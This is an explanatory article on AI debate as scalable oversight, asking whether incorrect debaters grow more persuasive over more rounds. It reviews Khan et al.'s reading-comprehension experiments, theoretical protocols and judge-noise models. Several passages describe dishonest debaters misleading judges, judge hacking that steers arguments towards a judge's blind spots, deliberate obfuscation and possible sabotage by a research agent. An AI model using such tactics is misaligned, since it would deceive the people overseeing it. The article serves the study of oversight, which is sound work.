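# Do incorrect debaters become more persuasive as an AI debate goes on?

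## How AI debate works and what the hypothesis says

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker or less informed judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods that let a weaker supervisor check a stronger system's work. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and researchers have since tried it with human debaters and language models.

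### Why have two models argue

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their answers. When people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, this training rewards answers that sound right, whether or not they are. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced debate as a remedy, compares it to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors may be able to tell which expert has the better argument even if they could not work out the answer themselves.

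In the post's example, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska. A second system recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply adds a fact the person had not considered, and the dispute narrows to a claim simple enough for the person to judge.

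AI debate relies on the assumption that the truth has an advantage in argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe this condition as lying being harder than refuting a lie. If the condition holds, training a model to win debates should teach it to make claims that withstand rebuttal, but if it fails, the same training could teach the model to trick or confuse the judge.

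The judge can be a model instead of a person. Human judgments are slow and expensive, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use a model of the previous generation as the judge when they train the next one. In their version of debate, one player defends a single proposed answer and a critic attacks it. The hypothesis about incorrect debaters comes from the older format, in which two debaters defend different answers.

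AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question among themselves and take a majority vote. These methods have no outside judge to persuade, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes them from debate before a judge.

### One debate from question to verdict

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) proposed the hypothesis in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and published several of their debate transcripts. In one, the question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story. In both answers, Teena is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the true answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the false one, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Both debaters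 have the whole story, but the judge, in this case a person, has only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

In round one, the debaters write at the same time. The correct debater (the one with the true answer) quotes Eddie insisting there must be uranium nearby and then proposing they eat their sandwiches and go home. The incorrect debater quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive.

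Before round two, each debater reads the other's opening. The correct debater objects that the talk about isotopes happens at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. The incorrect debater, which has not yet seen this objection, argues that the hike is also a lesson, citing another of Eddie's explanations, about chain reactions.

In round three, the correct debater repeats its point about the order of events, using the same quotes about the hike. The incorrect debater finally responds to this point, saying that the timing matters less than Teena's continual learning throughout the story. The judge picks the true answer with 85% confidence, noting that the conversation about isotopes seems to have taken place at dinner.

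The correct debater could not have made the objection that decided this debate in a one-round debate, because it had to read the false claim first. But it also had no chance to reply to the incorrect debater's last speech. An extra round lets the correct debater answer the latest false claim, but the incorrect debater can then make a new one.

### The reading-comprehension set-up

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for difficult questions. One group of readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and then five seconds to answer, while another group had no time limit. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong make up the hard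 half of the dataset. The readers without a time limit also marked the most tempting wrong option, called the best "distractor".

Khan and colleagues used only hard questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them. They kept a question only if every reader without a time limit had answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and they cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. A weaker wrong answer would have undermined the test, because models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend something plainly false, and a judge who sees a concession can pick the correct answer without weighing any argument.

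Researchers call this arrangement information asymmetry because the debaters can read the source and the judge cannot. It stands in for the case where AI systems know things their supervisors do not. The judge can reason as well as the debaters, and in some of the experiments OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead tested a gap in ability in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They hid no text from anyone, and had a strong model argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies before lay people and models that were mostly weaker than the debater.

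The judge cannot see the story, so debates use verified quotes to guard against debaters inventing evidence. Debaters mark their quotations, and software checks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge is told to trust only quotes that pass. The software checks only the wording, so a genuine quote can still come from the wrong scene or speaker. The incorrect debater in the Teena transcript relied on this limitation.

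Debates normally ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech and so at most 900 in the whole transcript. The prompt instructed debaters to open their case and supply context in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. The two debaters' prompts differed only in the answer to defend, and did not indicate which answer was true. Debaters could plan in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. The main experiments also used best-of-N sampling. The debating model wrote N candidate speeches (usually 16), a second model that could not see the story scored how persuasive each one was, and only the highest-scoring speech went into the transcript. Model judges read each finished debate twice, with the answers in swapped positions, because such judges tend to favour one position.

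Other studies arrange the speeches differently. In simultaneous debate, the format of the Teena transcript, the debaters write each round without seeing each other's argument for that round. In sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument from the same round. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that this may be unfair because the second speaker can rebut the first speaker's closing argument, but the first cannot reply. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating speeches.

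They also let the judge decide when to stop, with a small score penalty for every continuation. This design is sensible for testing how well debate works when the judge's time is limited, but poor for measuring the effect of length. Judges will presumably go on longer when a question is hard, so long debates would show lower accuracy even if the extra rounds did no harm. With a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter can run the same questions at several lengths and compare the judge's accuracy.

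### What researchers compare debate with

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The answer is false half the time, and the judge does not know when. The design imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In this case, the supervisor has to rely on one possibly dishonest expert, with no second opinion. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per speech and debaters 150, so that the judge read about the same amount of argument in both protocols.

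Two baselines show how much arguments could help the judge. In the naive baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, which measures how often the judge would be right by guesswork or prior knowledge. In the other, an expert judge reads the full story and answers directly.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had the two debaters swap answers and averaged each debater's win rates on the two sides. They call one debater more persuasive than another if its average win rate against that opponent is above one half.

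To rank many debaters at once they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first debater's predicted win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent has about a 64% chance. Researchers can also give the same model separate ratings for arguing for the true answer and for the false one.

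Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer. For debate, the researchers measured it with two copies of the same model arguing against each other, so that neither debater was more skilful. Judge accuracy in these debates is the correct debater's win rate. For consultancy, they averaged the judge's accuracy with correct consultants and with incorrect ones.

### The hypothesis

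When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, they found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate and made weaker ones less accurate. They suggested that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on, which is the hypothesis examined here. They also believed that the correct debater could offset the decline in accuracy by finding more of the best quotes for its answer.

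"More persuasive" can mean three things here, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

"More persuasive" can mean that the incorrect debater wins more often when debates have more rounds. Suppose a judge picks the true answer on 75 of 100 questions when debates last one round, and on 70 when they last four. The incorrect debater's win rate has risen from 25% to 30%. In this sense, the hypothesis barely explains the fall in accuracy, because that fall and the rise in the incorrect debater's win rate are the same fact. The cause could be that the false case grew stronger, the true case ran out of material, or the judge coped badly with a longer transcript. If the judge's accuracy stays level, the result doesn't support the hypothesis in this sense, because the incorrect debater wins exactly as often as before.

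An incorrect debater might also become more persuasive from speech to speech, so that its third speech is more convincing than its first. Best-of-N sampling produces a measure of this. The scoring model reads the transcript so far, a candidate speech, and a stock reply standing in for the opponent's. The score is the probability the model then gives to the speaker's answer. Researchers can compare these scores across rounds, but the earlier rounds affect the scores along with the new speech. One debater's scores also don't show who will win, because an incorrect debater whose speeches get weaker will still win more often if the correct debater's speeches weaken faster.

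Finally, one debater model can be more persuasive than another, as GPT-4-Turbo might be than an older model. The title of the paper by Khan and colleagues uses "more persuasive" in this sense, which is also what Elo ratings measure. This sense compares debaters in debates of a given length, so it doesn't show what extra rounds do. If two copies of one model debate and then swap answers, each will win half the time on average, regardless of the number of rounds or how often the false answer wins.

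## Why theory expected longer debates to favour the truth, and where it allows failure

The theory behind debate suggests that incorrect debaters should become less persuasive as a debate goes on. In the OpenAI paper that proposed debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat each exchange as a step towards a claim simple enough for the judge to check, so a longer debate should be able to settle harder questions. Their argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

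The premise holds only if every bad argument has a flaw that somebody can explain. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states this assumption and applies it at every level, so a bad objection to a good argument also has a flaw that can be explained. An opponent can then always answer a liar, as long as they can find the answer and the debate leaves room for it.

In the game Irving and his co-authors designed, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a false answer. Theorists therefore speak of honest and dishonest debaters, while experimenters assign the false answer to one side as a test. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater trained to win should end up honest.

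### Narrowing a dispute

The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments, objections and replies, usually far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it. Both sides pick the strongest next step they can find, so the way one path ends is evidence about the whole tree. In the holiday example, if the debater recommending Alaska had switched to Hawaii, it should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

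Counting prime numbers illustrates this narrowing. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a dishonest debater claims 26. It must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if those figures add up to 26, at least one is false. Say it gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. The opponent points to the upper half, the dishonest debater splits that half in two, and so on. After at most seven splits, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range up to a trillion takes about 40 splits.

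The extra rounds here help mostly at the end. If the debate stops after three splits, the disputed range still holds about a dozen numbers, and a judge who can test only one has no way to choose between the debaters.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes and playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

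Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and outputs 1 if the first debater wins. The first debater can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Under optimal play, the first debater wins if it has an opening statement that leaves it with a winning response to every reply, through to the end of the debate. With one statement, the judge can decide problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. Each further statement moves debate up one level in a hierarchy of presumably harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE.

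This theorem gives only limited support for longer debates. It guarantees that for each problem there is some judge, following the right procedure, for whom optimal play gives the right answer. Experiments instead add rounds for one fallible judge, and the theorem does not predict whether that judge's accuracy will rise or fall. Even under ideal conditions, more rounds add nothing once the judge can settle the question. Accuracy that stays level is therefore compatible with the theory, but the fall that Khan and colleagues found with weaker judges means that at least one of its assumptions failed.

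The OpenAI paper also proposes a way to detect failure. By the last statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, debate is not working. Researchers can check this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak for debates in text, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Only the two debaters see the image. They take turns showing the judge one pixel of the digit's ink until the judge has four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but a dishonest debater can choose pixels that mislead.

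The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen ink pixels. A search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, so the debaters needed no training. In the main version, each debater named a digit at the start and the judge picked the more likely of the two. In a harder version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one.

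| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar uncommitted | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The test was still lenient on the committed liar, because the search program tried all nine wrong digits for each image and the liar won if any of them fooled the judge. Commitment mattered because it stopped the liar from changing its answer to suit the pixels already revealed.

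The experiment can't isolate the effect of extra rounds on the rise from 85.2% to 88.9%, because the researchers trained a separate judge for each number of pixels, and the six-pixel judge was already better on random pixels. Debate's lead over random pixels shrank from 37 points to 29.5. Honesty had an advantage at both lengths, and having the last word increased it. The honest debater's win rate was about 3 points higher when the committed liar moved first, and 14 to 17 points higher when an uncommitted liar did.

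Most of the lies that still succeeded involved eights and nines. The judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only ink. An honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. Verified quotes have a similar limit, since no single quote can prove that something never happens in a story.

A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a comparison with consultancy. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate was barely more accurate than a simpler method that combines the same judge's readings of many random sets of pixels. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation but done little of the narrowing the theory describes. When the experimenters also trained the judges,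 debate did about as well as consultancy.

### What changes in a flat transcript

The narrowing argument is about recursive debates, in which the debaters split a claim into parts and keep arguing about one part. The reading-comprehension debates are flat, meaning that both debaters write about the whole question in every round and the judge reads everything at the end. In this format, a debater can drop a losing point and raise a new one without being automatically penalised.

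In the theory, a debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. A judge reading a flat transcript may accept the refutation and still believe the opponent's other points, especially if one of them has emotional appeal. Some questions also require weighing several pieces of evidence together, such as the question of Teena's role in the science-fiction story. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary, but the OpenAI paper leaves open whether this would give the right answer in general.

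Optimal play is another strong assumption. Khan and colleagues examined wrong verdicts and attributed most of them to the correct debater, mainly for choosing poor quotes.

Finally, the judge has to get the last step right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the winner's argument. In those cases, another round would probably not have helped, because the judge had already seen that objection.

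A longer debate may also help a debater that expects to lose. If only winning counts, such a debater gains from anything that makes the outcome less predictable, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose. This comes close to the hypothesis, although the false case need not become stronger if the judge loses track of the true one. Irving and his co-authors suggest having the judge award graded scores, so that a debater is penalised for a gamble that worsens its expected result.

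### Flaws that neither side can find

A recursive debate before a perfect judge can still fail if the honest debater can't locate the flaw in the opponent's argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments with people.

Their example also uses prime numbers. The number 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 93. A dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime and supports this with ten claims: no number from 2 to 10 divides it, none from 11 to 20 does, and so on up to 92. Only the claim about 81 to 90 is false.

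Anyone with a calculator can find the error. But if the number has several hundred digits, no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time, though a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test still shows that it is not prime. Both debaters then know that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one.

More rounds make the honest debater's position worse if it can only guess where the flaw is. When it has to challenge one of ten ranges, it has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the one whose claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten again, so the chance that the honest debater has picked a false claim every time falls to 1 in 100 after two rounds and 1 in 1,000 after three. Once it picks a true claim, the dishonest debater can defend that claim honestly to the end, and even a perfect judge will find nothing wrong.

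In theory, a longer debate can favour a false answer if the argument for it has a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find. In the reading-comprehension experiments, though, the story usually contains the passage that refutes a false claim. A correct debater may overlook that passage through poor search or judgment, but a better debater could avoid the mistake.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

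The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address flaws that a debater with limited computing power couldn't find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead assumes a realistic limit for the honest debater. In the simplest version of the protocol, one debater writes out its entire chain of reasoning, the other names a single step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If solving the problem takes T steps of computation, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of T log T. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

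Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use a review of studies on caffeine and learning to illustrate a version of debate for uncertain human judgments. One debater excludes the studies with clear flaws. Suppose it excludes one and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge that study alone, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

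The guarantee holds only if the debater can write out an argument that people could in principle check in full, and if the human judgments are sound. The version for uncertain judgments also requires that a small change in people's chances of approving individual steps changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The protocol then needs about K² human judgments, and the honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability, but this is different from adding rounds to a single debate.

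Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to recursive debate and changed the opponent's job. A prover splits its claim into subclaims. An estimator gives a probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits that subclaim in turn. It earns a reward if it is right about the direction of the error. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

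Obfuscation now helps the prover very little. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer all its subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. It also guarantees that an estimator with comparable computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The number ρ measures stability. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Then ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong,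 the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. The 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

An honest prover's guaranteed expected reward shrinks each time the prover splits a claim. After d splits it is 1/ρ^(d+1), so with ρ at 4 it is 1/256 for three splits and 1/1,024 for four. The estimator has to be more precise to tell honest from dishonest provers by such a small margin, and the theorem's bound on its computing effort grows roughly sixteenfold with each added split. The result supports debates deep enough to reach a checkable claim, but gives no reason to go deeper.

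It is uncertain whether training would produce these strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on *QuALITY* questions, and the models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Both the prover and the estimator started from a language model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the estimator learned from a simpler signal than the protocol prescribes. The experiment shows that a theoretical guarantee can fail to hold for trained models, but it is weak evidence about what capable models would do.

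### How much the judge has to read

A longer debate doesn't have to mean more work for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. For every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so the judge needs to inspect about 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

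One debater again writes out a full computation while the other points to a single error. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logic gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to locate the disputed gate and 3 more for its claimed output and two inputs.

According to a lemma in the same paper, the debaters can skip any round the judge never reads, and the debate still reaches the right verdict. The honest debater imagines some reply from its opponent and continues from there. Padding a debate with such rounds is therefore harmless in theory, because the judge knows where to look and ignores the rest.

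A language model given a flat transcript reads the padding too. The lemma also assumes all-powerful debaters, and the paper it comes from lists debates between real language models as an open question. The OpenAI paper had already considered a debate of 100 statements judged by a person who can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but Irving et al. thought that real people working this way might make more mistakes.

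### When the judge errs systematically

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at debate, that good play leads to mostly correct answers, that the agent stays accurate in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

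Whether good play leads to correct answers depends on the judge. Buhl and her co-authors compare a debate with an imaginary exhaustive one, in which the debaters pursue every argument and judges rule on every branch. A good protocol reaches the same verdict with much less work. But if the judges would be wrong in the exhaustive debate, perfect play in the short one leads to the same wrong verdict.

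Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. Systematic errors remain, and the developer has to show that these are small, both in the human judgments and in any model that imitates them. How small they must be is an open problem. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also warn that a debater in a recursive debate could use one word in two senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the switch, but a judge who reads a flat transcript might notice it.

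Systematic errors are dangerous because debaters can learn where the judge makes them. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. This is called judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues have observed it in training against model judges. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of false closing arguments, a debater that picks one at random succeeds 1% of the time. If the debater has 50 to choose from and knows the judge's weaknesses, its chance of finding one that works rises to about 40%, assuming the errors are independent and nobody replies.

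Juries are a partial remedy in Voudouris's analysis. If three jurors each independently err 20% of the time, their majority errs about 10% of the time. But if a shared bias gives each juror a 60% chance of error on some question, the majority will be wrong about 65% of the time, even if the jurors' errors are otherwise independent.

An added round gives a dishonest debater another chance to exploit a blind spot in the judge, and an honest one another chance to expose the attempt. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. Much depends on whether the honest debater can explain the mistake to a judge who is prone to making it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suspected that there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. If so, extra rounds could help a strong judge but mislead a weak one, even with the same debaters and questions.

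## The experiment on debate length behind the hypothesis

Khan and colleagues came close to testing whether the effect of extra rounds depends on the judge's ability. For an appendix to their 2024 paper, they had one pair of debaters hold debates of several lengths and had stronger and weaker models judge them. The hypothesis about incorrect debaters is their one-sentence interpretation of the results. They also suggest a different explanation in the same appendix, and measurements in a later appendix seem to conflict with the hypothesis.

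### Debates of one to six rounds

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 *QuALITY* questions for up to six rounds, using best-of-16 sampling. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate once debates went past two rounds. The accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, neither fell nor improved. Model judges did best after one or two rounds.

In the main experiments, which ran for three rounds, GPT-4-Turbo picked the true answer in about 76% of debates. Its accuracy was 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. It had room to improve, since its accuracy was 92.5% when it read the story itself.

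GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy may have risen or fallen by a few percentage points between one round and six, even though its measured curve is level. If a judge is right 75% of the time, the standard error over 400 questions is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two lengths is about 3 points if the errors are independent, and less if the judge tends to miss the same questions at both lengths. A peak at one or two rounds is also weak evidence that a judge this steady is most accurate there. Even if its true accuracy were the same at all six lengths, the highest of six independent measurements would be almost 3 points too high on average.

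Debaters know from their prompt that more rounds will follow, but not how many. They therefore write the first two rounds of a six-round debate under the same instructions as in a two-round debate. Any systematic difference in accuracy must come from the later speeches or from the way the judge handles them.

From round three onwards, the prompt repeats the same advice to list the opponent's criticisms, construct the best reply and find quotes to support it. A six-round debate therefore ends with four rounds of rebuttal. The debaters never have to narrow the dispute to a smaller claim, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of long debate that the theory recommends. The judge also has more to read. At the usual limit of 150 words per speech, six rounds can run to 1,800 words, compared with 300 for one round.

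Khan and colleagues used three rounds everywhere else, even though model judges did best with fewer. They considered three the minimum for a reasonable amount of interaction, because a debater can then criticise its opponent in round two and defend itself in round three. Three rounds also let a human judge intervene twice. They also wanted to avoid a problem found by Michael and colleagues, that human judges sometimes ended debates too early.

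### Two explanations for the decline

Khan and colleagues based the hypothesis on an experiment in which extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. As a remedy, they propose that the correct debater get better at recalling quotes. That proposal draws on human judges' mistakes in three-round debates, so applying it to model judges in longer debates is an extrapolation.

Their other explanation is that weaker judges cannot deliberate effectively as rounds continue. They warn elsewhere that trivial aspects of one side's argument can mislead these judges. If so, the false case may be no stronger in round six than in round two, but the judge is worse at weighing a longer exchange. The remedy would then be a better judge or a shorter transcript, and better quotes might help much less.

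The difference between judges favours the explanation that the weaker ones deliberate badly. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the speeches for every judge, so if the false case had become stronger over the rounds, GPT-4-Turbo should have lost accuracy as a judge too. Incorrect debaters could still have become more persuasive to the weaker judges alone, since a speech may persuade one model but not another. But that would be hard to distinguish from those judges deliberating badly.

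Ability may not be the only relevant difference between the judges. GPT-4-Turbo was also the scoring model that selected the speeches in best-of-16 sampling. When Khan and colleagues selected speeches with GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences. The weaker judges in the length experiment also read speeches that a different model had rated persuasive, and each extra round added two more such speeches.

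In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that extra speeches helped more when they deliberately weakened the judge. The weakened judge stayed most reliable when it read a solution, a criticism and a rebuttal, less so without the rebuttal, and least with the solution alone. With all three speeches, the model in training became almost as accurate as it did with a normal judge and no rebuttal. This seems to contradict the remark about deliberation, but the result covers three speeches at most, and a two-round debate already has four. The judges in the 2024 experiment had not yet declined at such short lengths.

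### What the accuracy curve can show

Because the judge has to choose one of the two answers,

incorrect debater's win rate = 1 − judge accuracy.

A falling curve shows that the incorrect debater wins more often, but not why.

This identity depends on judges having to pick a debater. If they could abstain, they might do so more often in long debates, and accuracy would fall without the incorrect debater winning more often.

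GPT-4-Turbo's flat accuracy curve supports the hypothesis even less. It is evidence of growing persuasiveness only if each round makes the true case more convincing, so that accuracy would have risen had the false case not improved too. The theory gives some reason to expect this, but only for debaters who play well and narrow the dispute. In these debates, the correct debater may have used its best quotes early and added little afterwards, in which case accuracy would stay level even if the false case did not improve.

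Consultancy is more informative, because the judge hears correct and incorrect consultants in separate conversations. If it believes a share c of the correct consultants and a share i of the incorrect ones, then

judge accuracy = ½ (c + 1 − i).

The share of correct consultants that judges believe and the share of incorrect ones can change independently, so researchers can see which side gained or lost. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, and that judges came to believe both kinds of consultant less often. In that case, accuracy rises only if incorrect consultants lose more trust than correct ones. Suppose a judge at first believes 95% of correct consultants and 87% of incorrect ones, which makes it 54% accurate. If the shares fall to 90% and 72%, its accuracy rises to 59%. A judge that guessed more often would also believe both kinds of consultant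 less, but its accuracy would fall.

Their explanation is that as the judge asks more questions, it defers less to the consultant. Longer consultancies contain more questions, so they differ in more than length. The judge asked no questions in the debate experiment. However, letting a model judge question the debaters in three-round debates did not improve accuracy, so questions don't help in every protocol.

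The consultancy result also counts against the simplest version of the deliberation account, which is that longer transcripts always make model judges less accurate. Consultants could write 300 words per speech, so six rounds of consultancy gave the judge as much argument to read as six rounds of debate. Either length alone does little to reduce accuracy, or the questioning more than offset its effect. Accuracy also had less room to fall in consultancy, because GPT-4-Turbo was right only 54% of the time with three rounds.

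### Three causes with the same result

A small model shows why a fall in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose each speech has a strength, and the lead in a round is the strength of the correct debater's speech minus that of the incorrect debater's. The judge adds up the leads, but misjudges the total by a random amount whose typical size is the judge's noise. Then

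judge accuracy = Φ(sum of leads / noise),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and larger values bring it closer to 100%.

The formula adapts L. L. Thurstone's standard model of comparative judgment. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes the original model, in which item i has a normally distributed score with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and beats item j with probability Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)). The formula adds the assumption that leads add up across rounds.

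Suppose the correct debater's speeches have a strength of 0.9 in each of the first two rounds, and the incorrect debater's have a strength of 0.5. The correct debater then leads by 0.4 per round, or 0.8 in total. With noise of 1, the judge is right 78.8% of the time. The table shows three ways a third round could lower this figure.

| Change in round three | Correct speech | Incorrect speech | Sum of leads | Noise | Judge accuracy |
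|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incorrect speech gets stronger | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 72.6% |
| The correct speech gets weaker | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 72.6% |
| The judge gets noisier | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 72.6% |

The incorrect debater's win rate rises from 21.2% to 27.4% in every row, but only in the top row do the incorrect debater's arguments get stronger. In the middle row, the correct debater runs short of good material, a problem that better recall of quotes would address. In the bottom row, the correct debater wins the third round, but the judge handles the longer transcript so badly that the verdict gets worse.

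A level accuracy curve is just as ambiguous. If the correct debater leads by 0.4 again in the third round and the noise stays at 1, accuracy rises to 88.5%. If the noise grows to 1.5, accuracy stays at 78.8%, the same as after two rounds. A researcher who saw only the level curve might conclude that the incorrect debater had caught up, although the correct debater had won all three rounds by the same margin.

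Noise can grow even if the judge reads every round equally well. Suppose the judge makes an independent error of the same typical size in each round. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, from 1 after two rounds to about 1.22 after three. To keep accuracy level, the correct debater must win the third round by about 0.18. If they win it by 0.1, accuracy falls to 76.9%. The judge can therefore become less accurate after a round that the correct debater wins, because the noise grows proportionally more than the lead.

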